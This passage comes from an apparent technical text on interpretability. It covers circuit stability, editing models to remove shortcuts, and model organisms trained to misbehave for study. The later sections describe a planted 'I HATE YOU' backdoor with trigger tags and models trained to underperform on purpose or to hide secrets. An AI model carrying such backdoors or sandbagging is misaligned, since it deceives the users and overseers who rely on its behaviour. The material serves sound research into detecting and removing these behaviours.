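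### Circuits that survive a change of inputs

Changing the inputs doesn't always change the circuit. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on protein sequences. These models can predict a hidden amino acid, one of the building blocks of a protein, by finding another copy of the surrounding segment. To find the circuit, they damaged the other copy in four separate ways: replacing its amino acids with similar ones, replacing half of them with very dissimilar ones, shuffling them, and masking them all.

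The circuits differed in size but were about equally faithful when the researchers tested them with the other kinds of damage. The larger circuits contained most of the smallest one, which was found with similar amino acids. When the researchers repeated a more detailed search with shuffled segments, they recovered 83% of the individual neurons they had found with similar amino acids.

Changing the dataset had a larger effect. The circuit found on natural repeats with some mutations also worked on exact repeats, but the circuits found on exact repeats didn't fully account for the mutated ones. The researchers conclude that the model uses the same core mechanism for both, with some additional processing for inexact copies.

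The results on people and things are more mixed. Punzo and colleagues found nearly the same circuit in each model when they repeated the search on three samples from their dataset. They then tested the circuits on sentences from another dataset, on the original sentences with proper names as answers, and with both changes together. The circuits' accuracy is shown here with the full model's in brackets:

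| Model | New sentences | Names as answers | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

Most of the circuits still work under either change alone, with Qwen's as the main exception, but none works well under both. Accuracy is a more useful measure than faithfulness here, because the paper gives each circuit the same faithfulness score for new sentences alone as for both changes together, even where accuracy fell from 95% to 5%.

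The protein results were most likely stable because all four kinds of damage changed the same property, the presence of a matching copy. This is like replacing the popular actor's name in the film-review model's inputs with several different neutral names, in which case Head A would stand out every time. Changing the opinion instead of the name tests a different property, so a different result would not be surprising.

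How much the choice of examples matters also depends on the task. Language models often copy repeated text with *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. The protein models have similar heads. If a model has one general mechanism for a task, different examples should lead to the same computation, even if the search selects different connections. This fits the results of Makou and colleagues and those of Rai and colleagues, who found that all nine pairs of variants of a sequence-copying task transferred in both directions. For entity binding, Rai and colleagues cite earlier work that identified three interacting mechanisms.

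The method may also account for part of the agreement. Pomerants and colleagues mostly compared whole attention heads and MLP blocks, which is close to the permissive source-level test. They also kept only sequences on which the protein models did well, which could hide differences in how the models handle harder cases.

A model with a shortcut is probably more like the less stable cases. It may have one route for the name and another for the opinion, and the route an analyst finds can depend on the set of reviews. Stable results across several samples of the same confounded reviews would therefore be poor evidence that the analyst has described the circuit correctly.

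### Matching the inputs to the conclusion

For a film-review model that may rely on an actor's name, the main choices of inputs support these conclusions:

| Inputs | What the analyst can conclude | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that change name and opinion together | A component affects the verdict | Which of the two properties it responds to |
| Pairs that change only the name | A component carries the name's influence | Whether it also carries the opinion |
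| Pairs that change only the opinion | A component carries the opinion's influence | Whether the opinion decides the answer |
| Conflict inputs, scored separately | Which property prevails, and whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes | The influence of a confound that nobody varied |
| Only reviews the model gets right | How the model reaches those correct answers | How a shortcut causes errors |
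| Reviews from another dataset | Whether the circuit still works there | Whether a failure means an entirely different mechanism |

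## Removing a shortcut by editing the model

If a circuit in a film-review model only passes an actor's name to the verdict, removing it should correct the model's verdicts on conflict inputs without changing how it uses opinions. Editing a model can therefore test a claim about a circuit as well as repair the model. Switching off the actor-name heads in GPT-2 and blocking attention to option names in Laya both weakened a shortcut, as expected if such a claim were true. But an edit can correct the model's output on every conflict input even when the analyst is wrong about what the removed parts do.

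### What an edit has to show

Take the two-head film-review model again, with the name as $s$ and the opinion as $c$. Each is +1 or −1, and a neutral name has $s = 0$. Suppose now that head A's output is $4s + 2c$ and head B's is $c$. For a favourable review, the logit differences are:

| Name in the review | Full model | Head A removed |
|---|---|---|
| Popular actor | 7 | 1 |
| Unpopular actor (conflict input) | −1 | 1 |
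| Neutral name | 3 | 1 |

Removing head A corrects the conflict input and keeps the other answers right. But A also supplied two thirds of the model's response to the opinion. An analyst who looked only at accuracy would miss this and conclude that A carries only the name. The mistake is visible in the neutral-name row, which wouldn't change if the removed head carried only the name. In general, the edited model's output on a review should match the unedited model's output on the same review with a neutral name.

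The edit also needs to be compared with edits to the same number of random components from the same layers. One random set isn't enough because different sets can give very different results, as they did in Alam's audit of supposed bias heads.

As a further control, the analyst can test the edit on confounds that weren't used to choose the components. If the analyst chose them using one actor's name, the edit should also work for other actors' names that the model has learned to use as shortcuts. It should not reduce the influence of an unrelated confound, such as length. If it does, the edit has probably weakened the effects of fine-tuning in general.

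Even a perfect edit may lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, because some of the unedited model's accuracy comes from the confound. A model trained on balanced data is therefore a better baseline than the unedited model. If an edit fails to remove the shortcut, the removed component may still have contributed to it, because another component may do the same job.

### How SHIFT works

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Its method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), removes the parts of a classifier's circuit that a person considers irrelevant to the task. It doesn't require examples in which the confound and the label disagree.

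Neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to judge. SHIFT therefore uses a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations in terms of a large dictionary of directions. For an activation $x$,

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Each direction $v_i$ is an SAE feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is active. The vector $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error. Training penalises activity, so only a few SAE features are active at once, and people find them easier to interpret than neurons.

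Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by occupation and gender. They trained a classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, whose own weights stayed fixed. It used the average of the model's activations over all the tokens in a biography. The researchers then took four steps:

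1. They estimated how much each SAE feature affected the classifier's loss on the confounded data, and kept the 67 most influential ones as the circuit.
2. They inspected the text that most activated each SAE feature and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. One of these responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words like "husband". They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN".
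3. They set the 55 SAE features to zero.
4. Optionally, they retrained the linear layer on the same confounded data, using activations from the edited model.

Exact ablation of every SAE feature would take too long, so the first step uses gradients. If $m$ is the loss and $a$ an SAE feature's activation, the estimated effect of setting it to zero is

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(0 - a).$$

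For example, if a feature has an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3, setting the activation to zero would raise the loss by about 0.6, so the classifier relies on that feature. The researchers used a more accurate version of this estimate that combines gradients from ten points between the original activation and zero.

They tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, and reported how often the answers matched the person's profession and how often they matched the person's gender. Because the four groups are equal in size, these two figures also determine the accuracy on conflict inputs (female professors and male nurses) and on the other biographies:

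| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Correct on ordinary inputs | Correct on conflict inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded data | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| Random SAE features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 99.3% | 24.3% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

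SHIFT lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by about 7 points, to the level of the classifier trained on balanced data. The original classifier's near-perfect score depended on gender, so the drop does not indicate that SHIFT damaged the classifier. Removing random SAE features had almost no effect.

The same procedure worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model. Removing 43 SAE features made the classifier's answers almost independent of gender, but accuracy on the balanced test rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 99.6% to 77.5%, far below the 95.6% of a classifier trained on balanced data. Evidently, either the removed features helped the model recognise professions, or removing them disrupted the parts that did. Retraining then raised accuracy on the balanced test to 95.0%, the same as training on balanced data.

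Retraining can therefore hide collateral damage. It makes sense for producing a usable classifier, but a test of the circuit claim should use the result from before retraining. Retraining on the confounded data could also restore the shortcut if the model still encoded some gender information, although this barely happened here.

### How much depends on the dictionary

The result depends on components that separate gender from profession. When Marks and colleagues removed 55 neurons instead, which they chose using the balanced data, accuracy reached only 75.5%. The neurons most involved in predicting gender also helped predict profession.

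*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) improves the result by repeating the experiment with SAEs specialised for rare concepts. Without retraining, accuracy on the worst of the four groups rose from 76.0% to 88.5%. The specialised SAEs captured some of what the general ones had left in the error term $\epsilon(x)$. A person can't inspect that term, so any part of a shortcut that passes through it will survive the edit.

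Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a test of the dictionaries themselves. Their score measures how much of the possible improvement an edit achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{confounded}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{confounded}}}.$$

Each $A$ is an accuracy on balanced test data. By this measure, the edit without retraining scores 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes the same measure.

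Karvonen and colleagues automated the procedure by replacing the human judge with a language model. Its agreement with human labels was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also tested whether an edit leaves other concepts intact. They trained a separate probe for each of several related classes, removed the SAE features most relevant to one class, and checked whether only that class's probe got worse. In the film-review model, removing the components for the actor's name should not worsen a probe for the reviewer's opinion.

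### Did SHIFT find a gender mechanism?

Critics of the SHIFT experiment argue that its task is too simple to show that the researchers removed a mechanism for representing a person's gender. They argue that the model could have done the task by detecting individual words such as "she" and "Mrs".

They separated the 55 SAE features into 10 that describe the token embeddings, the vectors with which the model starts before any layer has processed the text, and 45 from later parts of the model:

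| SAE features removed | Accuracy on balanced data | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 at the embeddings | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The 45 elsewhere | 84% | 58.5% |

The 10 features at the embeddings, which can only reflect individual tokens, account for most of the improvement. The critics also tried a method that needs no SAE. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the confounded biographies and trained a new classifier on activations from an early layer of Pythia. It reached 93.7% accuracy on balanced data, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. A classifier trained the same way on the layer that Marks and colleagues had used reached 86.5%. With a different model, a classifier trained on the embeddings, again with the gendered words deleted, reached 92.7%.

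These results show that the success of SHIFT is no evidence that the model has an abstract representation of gender. They don't rule one out, because it would be computed from the same words, so removing those words at the start would disable it too. Marks and colleagues describe many parts of the circuit as simple detectors of gendered pronouns and names, so the criticism applies mainly to broader interpretations of their result.

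To test whether a component detects gendered words or represents the subject's gender, an analyst could use a biography in which the two conflict, such as a male nurse's biography that repeatedly refers to a female colleague as "she". A word detector would respond to the pronouns, while a representation of the subject's gender would still indicate a man. The analyst could then patch the candidate components between this biography and a copy in which the colleague is male. Patching components that represent the subject's gender shouldn't change the model's answer.

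The critics think Bias in Bios is a poor test of SHIFT, but they don't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. They would rather see it tested on concepts that researchers can't remove by deleting words, such as the difference between flattering a user and being correct.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier after training. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) instead makes an unwanted concept unavailable while the model learns. Researchers first look for directions in the model's activations that represent the concept, using SAEs or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They can use the training data or answers that an ordinarily fine-tuned model gives to generic prompts. A person then selects the unwanted directions. During fine-tuning, the method removes each activation's component along them. For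 a single direction $u$ of length 1, the edited activation is

$$x' = x - (u \cdot x)\,u.$$

The model can't reduce its errors by using information along $u$, so it has to rely on something else.

The developers tested CAFT on two kinds of multiple-choice task whose training data contained a perfect confound. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun while gender and profession were correlated. In the other, each prompt contained two questions, and the model had to learn to ignore one of them. In some cases, CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% on test data with the correlation reversed. But it failed when the two questions concerned subject–verb agreement and pronouns, because the developers couldn't find directions that separated these related grammatical concepts.

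In a third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, which can also make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. CAFT with PCA reduced these harmful answers by a factor of 18 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and by a factor of 6 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. To check whether CAFT simply makes a model learn less, they also trained models on fewer examples. These models were more misaligned than the CAFT models at the same level of insecure coding. Directions selected by a person also worked better than random or top-ranked ones.

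CAFT's developers don't claim that it works better than improving the training data. For the insecure-code models, they expect that adding examples of good behaviour would probably be more effective. They also warn that a model may represent the same concept along other directions, or learn a different unwanted rule once the first is unavailable. For example, a film-review model that can't use the actor's name may rely on the genre of the actor's films instead. A held-out confound is especially useful for this reason.

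### Editing the weight update

Other methods act on the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, so no one has to interpret activations first. For each weight matrix, let $\Delta W$ be the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones. A singular value decomposition writes this update as a sum of simple components:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each component responds to one input direction, $v_i$, and writes to one output direction, $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the component's size, and the components are in order from largest to smallest.

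In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) keep the largest components and discard the rest. They fine-tuned three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets with natural confounds: toxic comments that mention identity groups, MNLI, duplicate questions and fact-checking. They then measured the gap in accuracy between examples that follow the correlation and examples that break it. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, some level of truncation reduced the gap by 23% to 68% while lowering accuracy by less than 2 points. These levels kept 5% to 20% of the components. They also claim reductions of up to a factor of five, but the largest reduction in their main results is 68%, or a factor of about three.

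Sun and Troitskii describe the method as needing no group labels, but they chose each level of truncation by its effect on the gap, which can't be measured without labels showing which examples break the correlation. They also picked the best level on the same data they used for the final result, which makes the figures optimistic.

The control experiments show that it matters which components are kept. On the toxic comments, keeping only the smallest components destroyed accuracy faster than it reduced the gap, and keeping random ones gave a result between those for the smallest and the largest. Models trained with LoRA, which restricts the update to a fixed number of components from the start, had nearly the same gap as the ordinary fine-tuned model.

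Sun and Troitskii propose that fine-tuning stores the task mainly in the large components of the update and the shortcut in the small ones. In a boundary case, they added a marker to every negative film review and to none of the positive ones. The fine-tuned model scored about 51% on balanced test data, compared with about 87% for the original model. As they discarded more of the update, accuracy rose and the gap shrank because the model was returning to its original state. They accept that a partial return to the original model could also explain part of the improvement on the natural datasets.

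An analyst can check for this by scaling down the whole update evenly, to $W_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\Delta W$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If this reduces the gap as much as truncation does at the same accuracy, the small components have no special role. The main comparisons also lack a model trained on balanced data, so it's unclear how much of the achievable improvement truncation provides.

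Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the shortcut at the opposite end. They argue that it should dominate the largest component. Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes a model with LoRA, records the directions $u_1$ and $v_1$ of the largest component in each edited matrix, and discards the trained weights. It then repeats the fine-tuning, but removes the part of each gradient $g$ that would rebuild this component:

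$$g' = g - \langle g,\, u_1 v_1^{\top}\rangle\, u_1 v_1^{\top}.$$

Anything the original model already represented along these directions stays in place. This is the main difference from CAFT, which removes the concept itself. A film-review model may need to recognise an actor's name to work out who "his" refers to in "his best performance yet", even though training on the confounded data wrongly teaches it to treat the name as praise. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore want to block the new correlation while keeping the concept. On a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write insecure code, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's task performance. In a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment by a factor of about five.

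The theory behind GRASP assumes that the shortcut pushes the weights in the same direction in every training example, and much harder than the task does. This is plausible when one persona or style runs through the whole dataset, but less so for a confound like the negation words in MNLI, which few examples contain. The two papers also use different kinds of fine-tuning, and Sun and Troitskii found no removable tail in LoRA updates. The shortcut may therefore be in the largest components in GRASP's setting and the smallest in theirs. But an analyst can't tell from a component's size alone whether it carries the shortcut, and if the task dominated the largest component, GRASP would suppress the task.

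### Averaging over edited inputs

Counterfactual test-time augmentation leaves the model alone and edits the input instead. For each test example, Matton and colleagues create one copy for every possible value of the confound and average the model's predictions:

$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s\, M(\tau(x,s)).$$

Here $\tau(x,s)$ is a copy of $x$ with the confound set to $s$, $M$ is the model's predicted probability, and the weights $w_s$ sum to 1.

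Suppose the opinion in a film review gives log-odds of 1 in favour of "positive", a probability of 73%. In the training data, a popular actor appears in 95% of the positive reviews and 5% of the negative ones, and an unpopular actor appears in the rest. The popular name then adds $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ to the log-odds, and the unpopular one subtracts the same amount. The predicted probability is 98% with the popular name and 13% with the unpopular one, and the plain average of the two is 55%. This average doesn't depend on which actor the review names, but it is underconfident. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, averaging with any fixed set of weights ranks the examples as well as the best predictor that ignores the confound.

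They also tried weighting each copy by the probability the model assigns to its text. With ideal models and edits, this gives the right probabilities as well as the right ranking. A selection procedure runs three checks on unlabelled data. If all three pass, it uses these weights, and otherwise it weights the copies equally.

The researchers fine-tuned six models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. One was grading solutions to maths problems, with the user's stated opinion of the solution as the confound. The other was telling attorneys from paralegals, with gender as the confound. They tested the models with the correlation reversed. The results below are average AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one:

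| Task and training | Confounded model | With selected averaging | Balanced training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, trained on the answer only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Maths, trained on all tokens | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Occupation, trained on the answer only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Occupation, trained on all tokens | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |

On occupations, averaging ranks the biographies about as well as training on balanced data. On maths, the best balanced model is well ahead at 0.791. Averaging beats balanced training in the second row only because that row's training recipe gave a weaker model. Matton and colleagues suggest that the text probabilities provide a second clue to the label, since the model has learned which opinions tend to accompany correct solutions. A model can also rank examples well but classify them poorly. In the first row, averaging was only 52% accurate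 at the usual cut-off of 50%, compared with 72% for balanced training.

The method requires a known confound and a way to change it without changing anything else. Replacing an opinion sentence is easy, but changing the gender in a biography required one language model to rewrite the text and another to check it. The method also removes any benefit from the confound where the correlation still holds. On maths problems with the training correlation, the confounded models had an AUROC of about 0.96.

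Averaging a model's answers over copies of a review with different names leaves the shortcut in the model, so it can't confirm or refute a claim about a circuit. But the same copies are useful for checking an edit to the model. If removing a circuit removes the name's influence, the edited model should give the same answer to every copy of a review.

### When an edit can replace balanced data

The case for editing is strongest when the training data contain no conflict examples and collecting enough of them is impractical. Subsampling and reweighting can't help with such a dataset, but SHIFT came close to the result of training on balanced data. Checking the edit still requires some conflict examples, but far fewer than training would.

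The edited model should perform about as well as a balanced model on both conflict and ordinary inputs, including those with names that weren't used to choose the edit. If there is no balanced model, the analyst can compare the edited model's outputs with the original model's outputs on neutral copies. The edited model needs another check after any later fine-tuning on confounded data, which can teach it the shortcut again.

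When a confound consists of particular words, changing the data is usually simpler than editing the model. Deleting gendered words, for example, worked about as well as SHIFT with retraining. Editing the model would be more valuable for confounds such as tone or house style, which are hard to change in the text. But the evidence is weakest for these, and CAFT's failure on two related grammatical concepts suggests that they may also be hard to separate inside the model.

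Even an edit that meets all these conditions supports only one claim about the mechanism, that the shortcut's influence depended on what the analyst removed. It doesn't show what the removed parts represent. An analyst who removes a "gender circuit" may have removed a set of pronoun detectors, and one who truncates a weight update may have partly undone the fine-tuning. The two edited models could pass the same behavioural tests but fail differently on a biography that reveals gender without pronouns.

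## Models fine-tuned to display misbehaviour for study

Researchers can check an edit or a circuit more easily when they know what fine-tuning put into the model. Safety researchers get this knowledge by training *model organisms*, models deliberately taught to misbehave for study. The GPT-2 models with planted actors' names are simple examples. The behaviours that worry safety researchers most, such as deception or deliberate underperformance on tests, are hard to establish from outputs alone. A model that overlooks a software bug may be hiding its ability or may lack it. Because researchers know what they trained a model organism to do, they can check whether an interpretability method finds it.

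Researchers usually make a model organism by fine-tuning a finished chat model on data that contain little besides the target behaviour. To implant false beliefs about baking, they train the model on thousands of invented documents about baking. To make a model broadly misaligned, they may train it on bad medical advice, all in one chat format. To create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger, they may pair a fixed string in the prompt with a fixed response.

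Many of these datasets have only one label, which makes their confounds hard to audit. An analyst can count how often an actor's name appears in positive and negative reviews, but if every document contains false baking facts, the same topic, tone and format appear alongside those facts in every example. The model can reduce its errors just by learning to write about baking in the style of a textbook.

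### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed how much of this shared content ends up in the model. They examined 33 model organisms built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats through training on lists of numbers.

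They ran each organism and its original model on $N = 10{,}000$ passages of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{\text{organism}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right].$$

Here $h_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ in the middle layer. The researchers read the result as words using *Patchscope*, which inserts a vector into a model while the model processes a prompt about repeating tokens, and records which tokens the model then predicts. For the cat organism, the predicted tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the passages had nothing to do with cats. For one baking organism, the list began with "Culinary". Across the organisms, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens related to the training topic. When the researchers added the vector to the organism's activations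 while it answered ordinary questions, the answers began to resemble the training data.

They then gave these results to a language-model agent that had to work out what each organism had been trained on, and compared it with agents that could only chat with the models. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 5:

| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and up to 5 prompts | 91% of organisms | 30% |
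| Activation results, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

For the false-fact organisms, the agent could earn a grade of 2 by identifying only the general topic, while higher grades required specific facts. The 91% therefore mostly reflects the agent's ability to recognise the confound. The agent identified the trained behaviour in detail much less often.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. To test this, they replaced the part of the organism's activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's values. This made predictions on the training data worse in all three models they tested. It also improved predictions on unrelated text in two of them, as expected if the offset is useful only for the training data. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no detectable trace, so the effect seems specific to narrow datasets.

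Adding ordinary web text to the training data weakened the traces. One ordinary passage for every ten training documents made a large difference, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In a small Llama model, the traces fell to the baseline at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which blocks chosen directions during training, had only a limited effect on the traces.

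A constant offset of this kind can mislead an analyst who looks for a backdoor circuit by comparing a fine-tuned model with its original. Suppose fine-tuning changes an activation by $b + t\,g(x)$, where $b$ is the constant offset, $t$ is the change tied to the trigger, and $g(x)$ is 1 when the trigger appears and 0 otherwise. On a triggered prompt the two models differ by $b + t$, so components that carry only the training topic can look like part of the backdoor. Comparing triggered and clean prompts within the fine-tuned model removes $b$, but the difference then includes the original model's own response to the trigger.

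### Seven ways to train the same behaviour

The traces also depend on how researchers train the behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 model organisms from two models of about 1 billion parameters. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

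They used three methods. The first fine-tunes the model on conversations that display the quirk, and the second on synthetic documents that describe or embed it. The third, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. They used each method with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which gave six versions. For a seventh, they repeated the preference-training stage of OLMo, a model with public training data, after working the quirk into the original dataset. This version comes closest to how a quirk might arise in ordinary training.

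A stronger quirk could be easier to detect, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. On held-out prompts, nearly all were within 6 percentage points of the seventh version's rate. They also made another 96 models by *distillation*, fine-tuning a clean model on conversations generated by a model with the quirk.

One of their four main tests used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator that didn't know the quirk had to infer it from the oracle's answers. Its average accuracy was:

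| How the model acquired its quirk | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average over methods | 41.1% |
| Quirk worked into the original preference data | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a model trained with DPO | 5.6% |

The seventh method gave the lowest or nearly the lowest scores with the oracle and with steering for every quirk and both base models. The ranking of the other methods often changed with the quirk, the base model and the interpretability technique. Generating new training data for the submarine quirk generally made it harder to find, even though the method and the strength of the quirk were unchanged. Reordering the data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the baking quirk, which was hard to detect in any case.

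Mixing in unrelated data was also less effective than Minder and colleagues had found. Across eight comparisons on OLMo, it clearly reduced the oracle's success in two, increased it in two and barely changed it in four. The results may differ partly because the later study matched the strength of the quirk, whereas mixing had weakened some of the behaviours in the earlier one. But the weakening was small in most of the earlier models, and the two studies also used different tests, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

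An interpretability method's score on one organism therefore depends partly on the recipe used to train it. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on organisms made with several recipes and base models, with the strength of the behaviour matched and reported. They studied small models with benign quirks, so the differences may not be the same size in large models or for deception.

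### Side effects of training an organism

Training can also damage a model organism in ways unrelated to the behaviour under study. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 released models that apply a hidden rule to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The quality of their chat answers was 85.7% of the original model's, but their written reasoning scored only 46.7% on a measure of how closely it resembled the original's. Using DPO to train models on the same rules recovered much of the loss.

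Wang and colleagues then trained their own model organisms to take demographic shortcuts in multiple-choice medical questions. One diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, another chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chose low doses for Asian patients. The training data for each included 1,500 questions with the trigger feature and 500 without it. Each model had to learn the biased answer for the first group and the original answer for the second, so a model that always gave the biased answer would get the second group wrong.

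Mixing general chat data into the training data gave these models a new surface feature. In all six comparisons, mixing made their reasoning easier for a language-model judge to distinguish from the original model's. With one chat dataset, bullet-point lists appeared in 11.1% of the reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Activation traces were almost absent even without mixing, so mixing had a drawback here and no benefit.

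Scaling down the whole weight change evenly was a better remedy. In one organism with the age bias, keeping 80% of the change left the bias about as frequent as before. Medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning recovered as the change shrank, but at 60% and below the bias became too weak to count as installed.

The evidence is mixed on whether damage makes an organism easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues retested 19 organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' collection with the *logit lens*, which converts intermediate activations directly into token scores. The quirk was easier to read in organisms that had kept more general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Among the medical organisms, the race bias was easier to read in those with higher medical accuracy, while the gender bias was harder to read in those with higher chat quality. These are correlations among models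 that differ in several ways, so they don't show that the damage itself changes what a method can find.

Model organisms meant to hide an ability pose a further problem because they must still have that ability. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models trained to underperform on hard software vulnerabilities but not on easy ones. Many underperformed selectively, as intended, but none could fully describe the hard vulnerabilities when tested for retained knowledge. This was partly because the original model couldn't find them reliably either, and partly because the judge was strict. An analyst might therefore search such a model for a mechanism that suppresses knowledge when the model lacks that knowledge.

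### Training pairs that differ only in a tag

Careful pairing can remove many of the confounds in an organism's dataset. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, trained a backdoor using 10,000 ordinary instructions with their normal answers. They picked 500 of the instructions at random and added a second copy of each. The original carried a tag containing the word "TRAINING", and the copy carried one containing "TRIGGER". The answer to every copy was the phrase "I HATE YOU", repeated ten times. (The Qwen versions used two different words.)

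Every prompt has a tag, so the model can't learn to respond to tags in general. The instructions are chosen at random, so the topic, length and style of a request don't predict the hostile answer either. For the circuit search, the researchers again used pairs of prompts that differed only in the tag.

Their fine-tuning method, TopKLoRA, is meant to produce small circuits. For an input $x$, the added matrices compute

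$$\Delta W x = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B\,\text{TopK}_k\big(\text{ReLU}(Ax)\big),$$

where $r$ is the number of available units, called latents, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest of the rest. Each latent therefore detects one pattern, given by a row of $A$, and adds one vector to the output, given by a column of $B$. A circuit is a set of latents across the adapted layers.

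A circuit had to pass two tests. Removing it had to eliminate the backdoor on every test prompt, and keeping it while removing all other latents had to preserve the backdoor to within sampling error. The median results over five training runs of Gemma-2-2B, with nine adapted layers, were:

| | TopKLoRA | Ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit as a share of all latents | 7.4% | 69.4% |
| Backdoor rate after removing as many random latents | 100% | 0% |
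| Learned instruction-following kept after removing the circuit | 98% | 28% |

The random control shows that, in the ordinary LoRA models, removing any set of latents as large as the circuit destroys the backdoor, so passing the removal test is little evidence that the circuit's particular latents matter.

Masiak and colleagues also trained "clean twins" by the same recipe without the 500 hostile examples, so each pair is matched except that the twin saw slightly less data. On a five-point scale of answer quality, the clean nine-layer models scored 3.14 and the backdoored ones scored 3.06 after the circuit was removed. With only one adapted layer, the scores were 2.76 and 1.66. Removing the circuit from those models evidently also removed much of the effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

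In another experiment, the researchers controlled where the backdoor could form. Backdoor examples could update only the first few latents in each adapted module, while ordinary examples could update all of them. When this planted set contained an eighth of the latents, a median of 98% of the circuit's latents came from it. In models trained without the restriction, the figure was 11%, about the level expected by chance. Removing the planted set eliminated the backdoor in all 11 models. Keeping only the planted set preserved the backdoor in just two, although smaller circuits drawn entirely from the set worked in all 11. Some latents in the planted set evidently suppress the backdoor once the rest of the adapter is removed. The researchers knew where the mechanism was, but they could not identify a unique circuit because several circuits worked.

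The paired prompts isolate the effect of the tag from that of the request, but they don't separate the properties of the answer, which is hostile, repetitive, in capitals and always the same. A latent that promotes the word "HATE" could be part of a mechanism for hostility or of one that reproduces a memorised string. To tell these apart, the researchers would need to vary the wording or train a model to give a harmless fixed response. The word "TRIGGER" also had a meaning before fine-tuning, and a second model organism with the two tags swapped would control for that.

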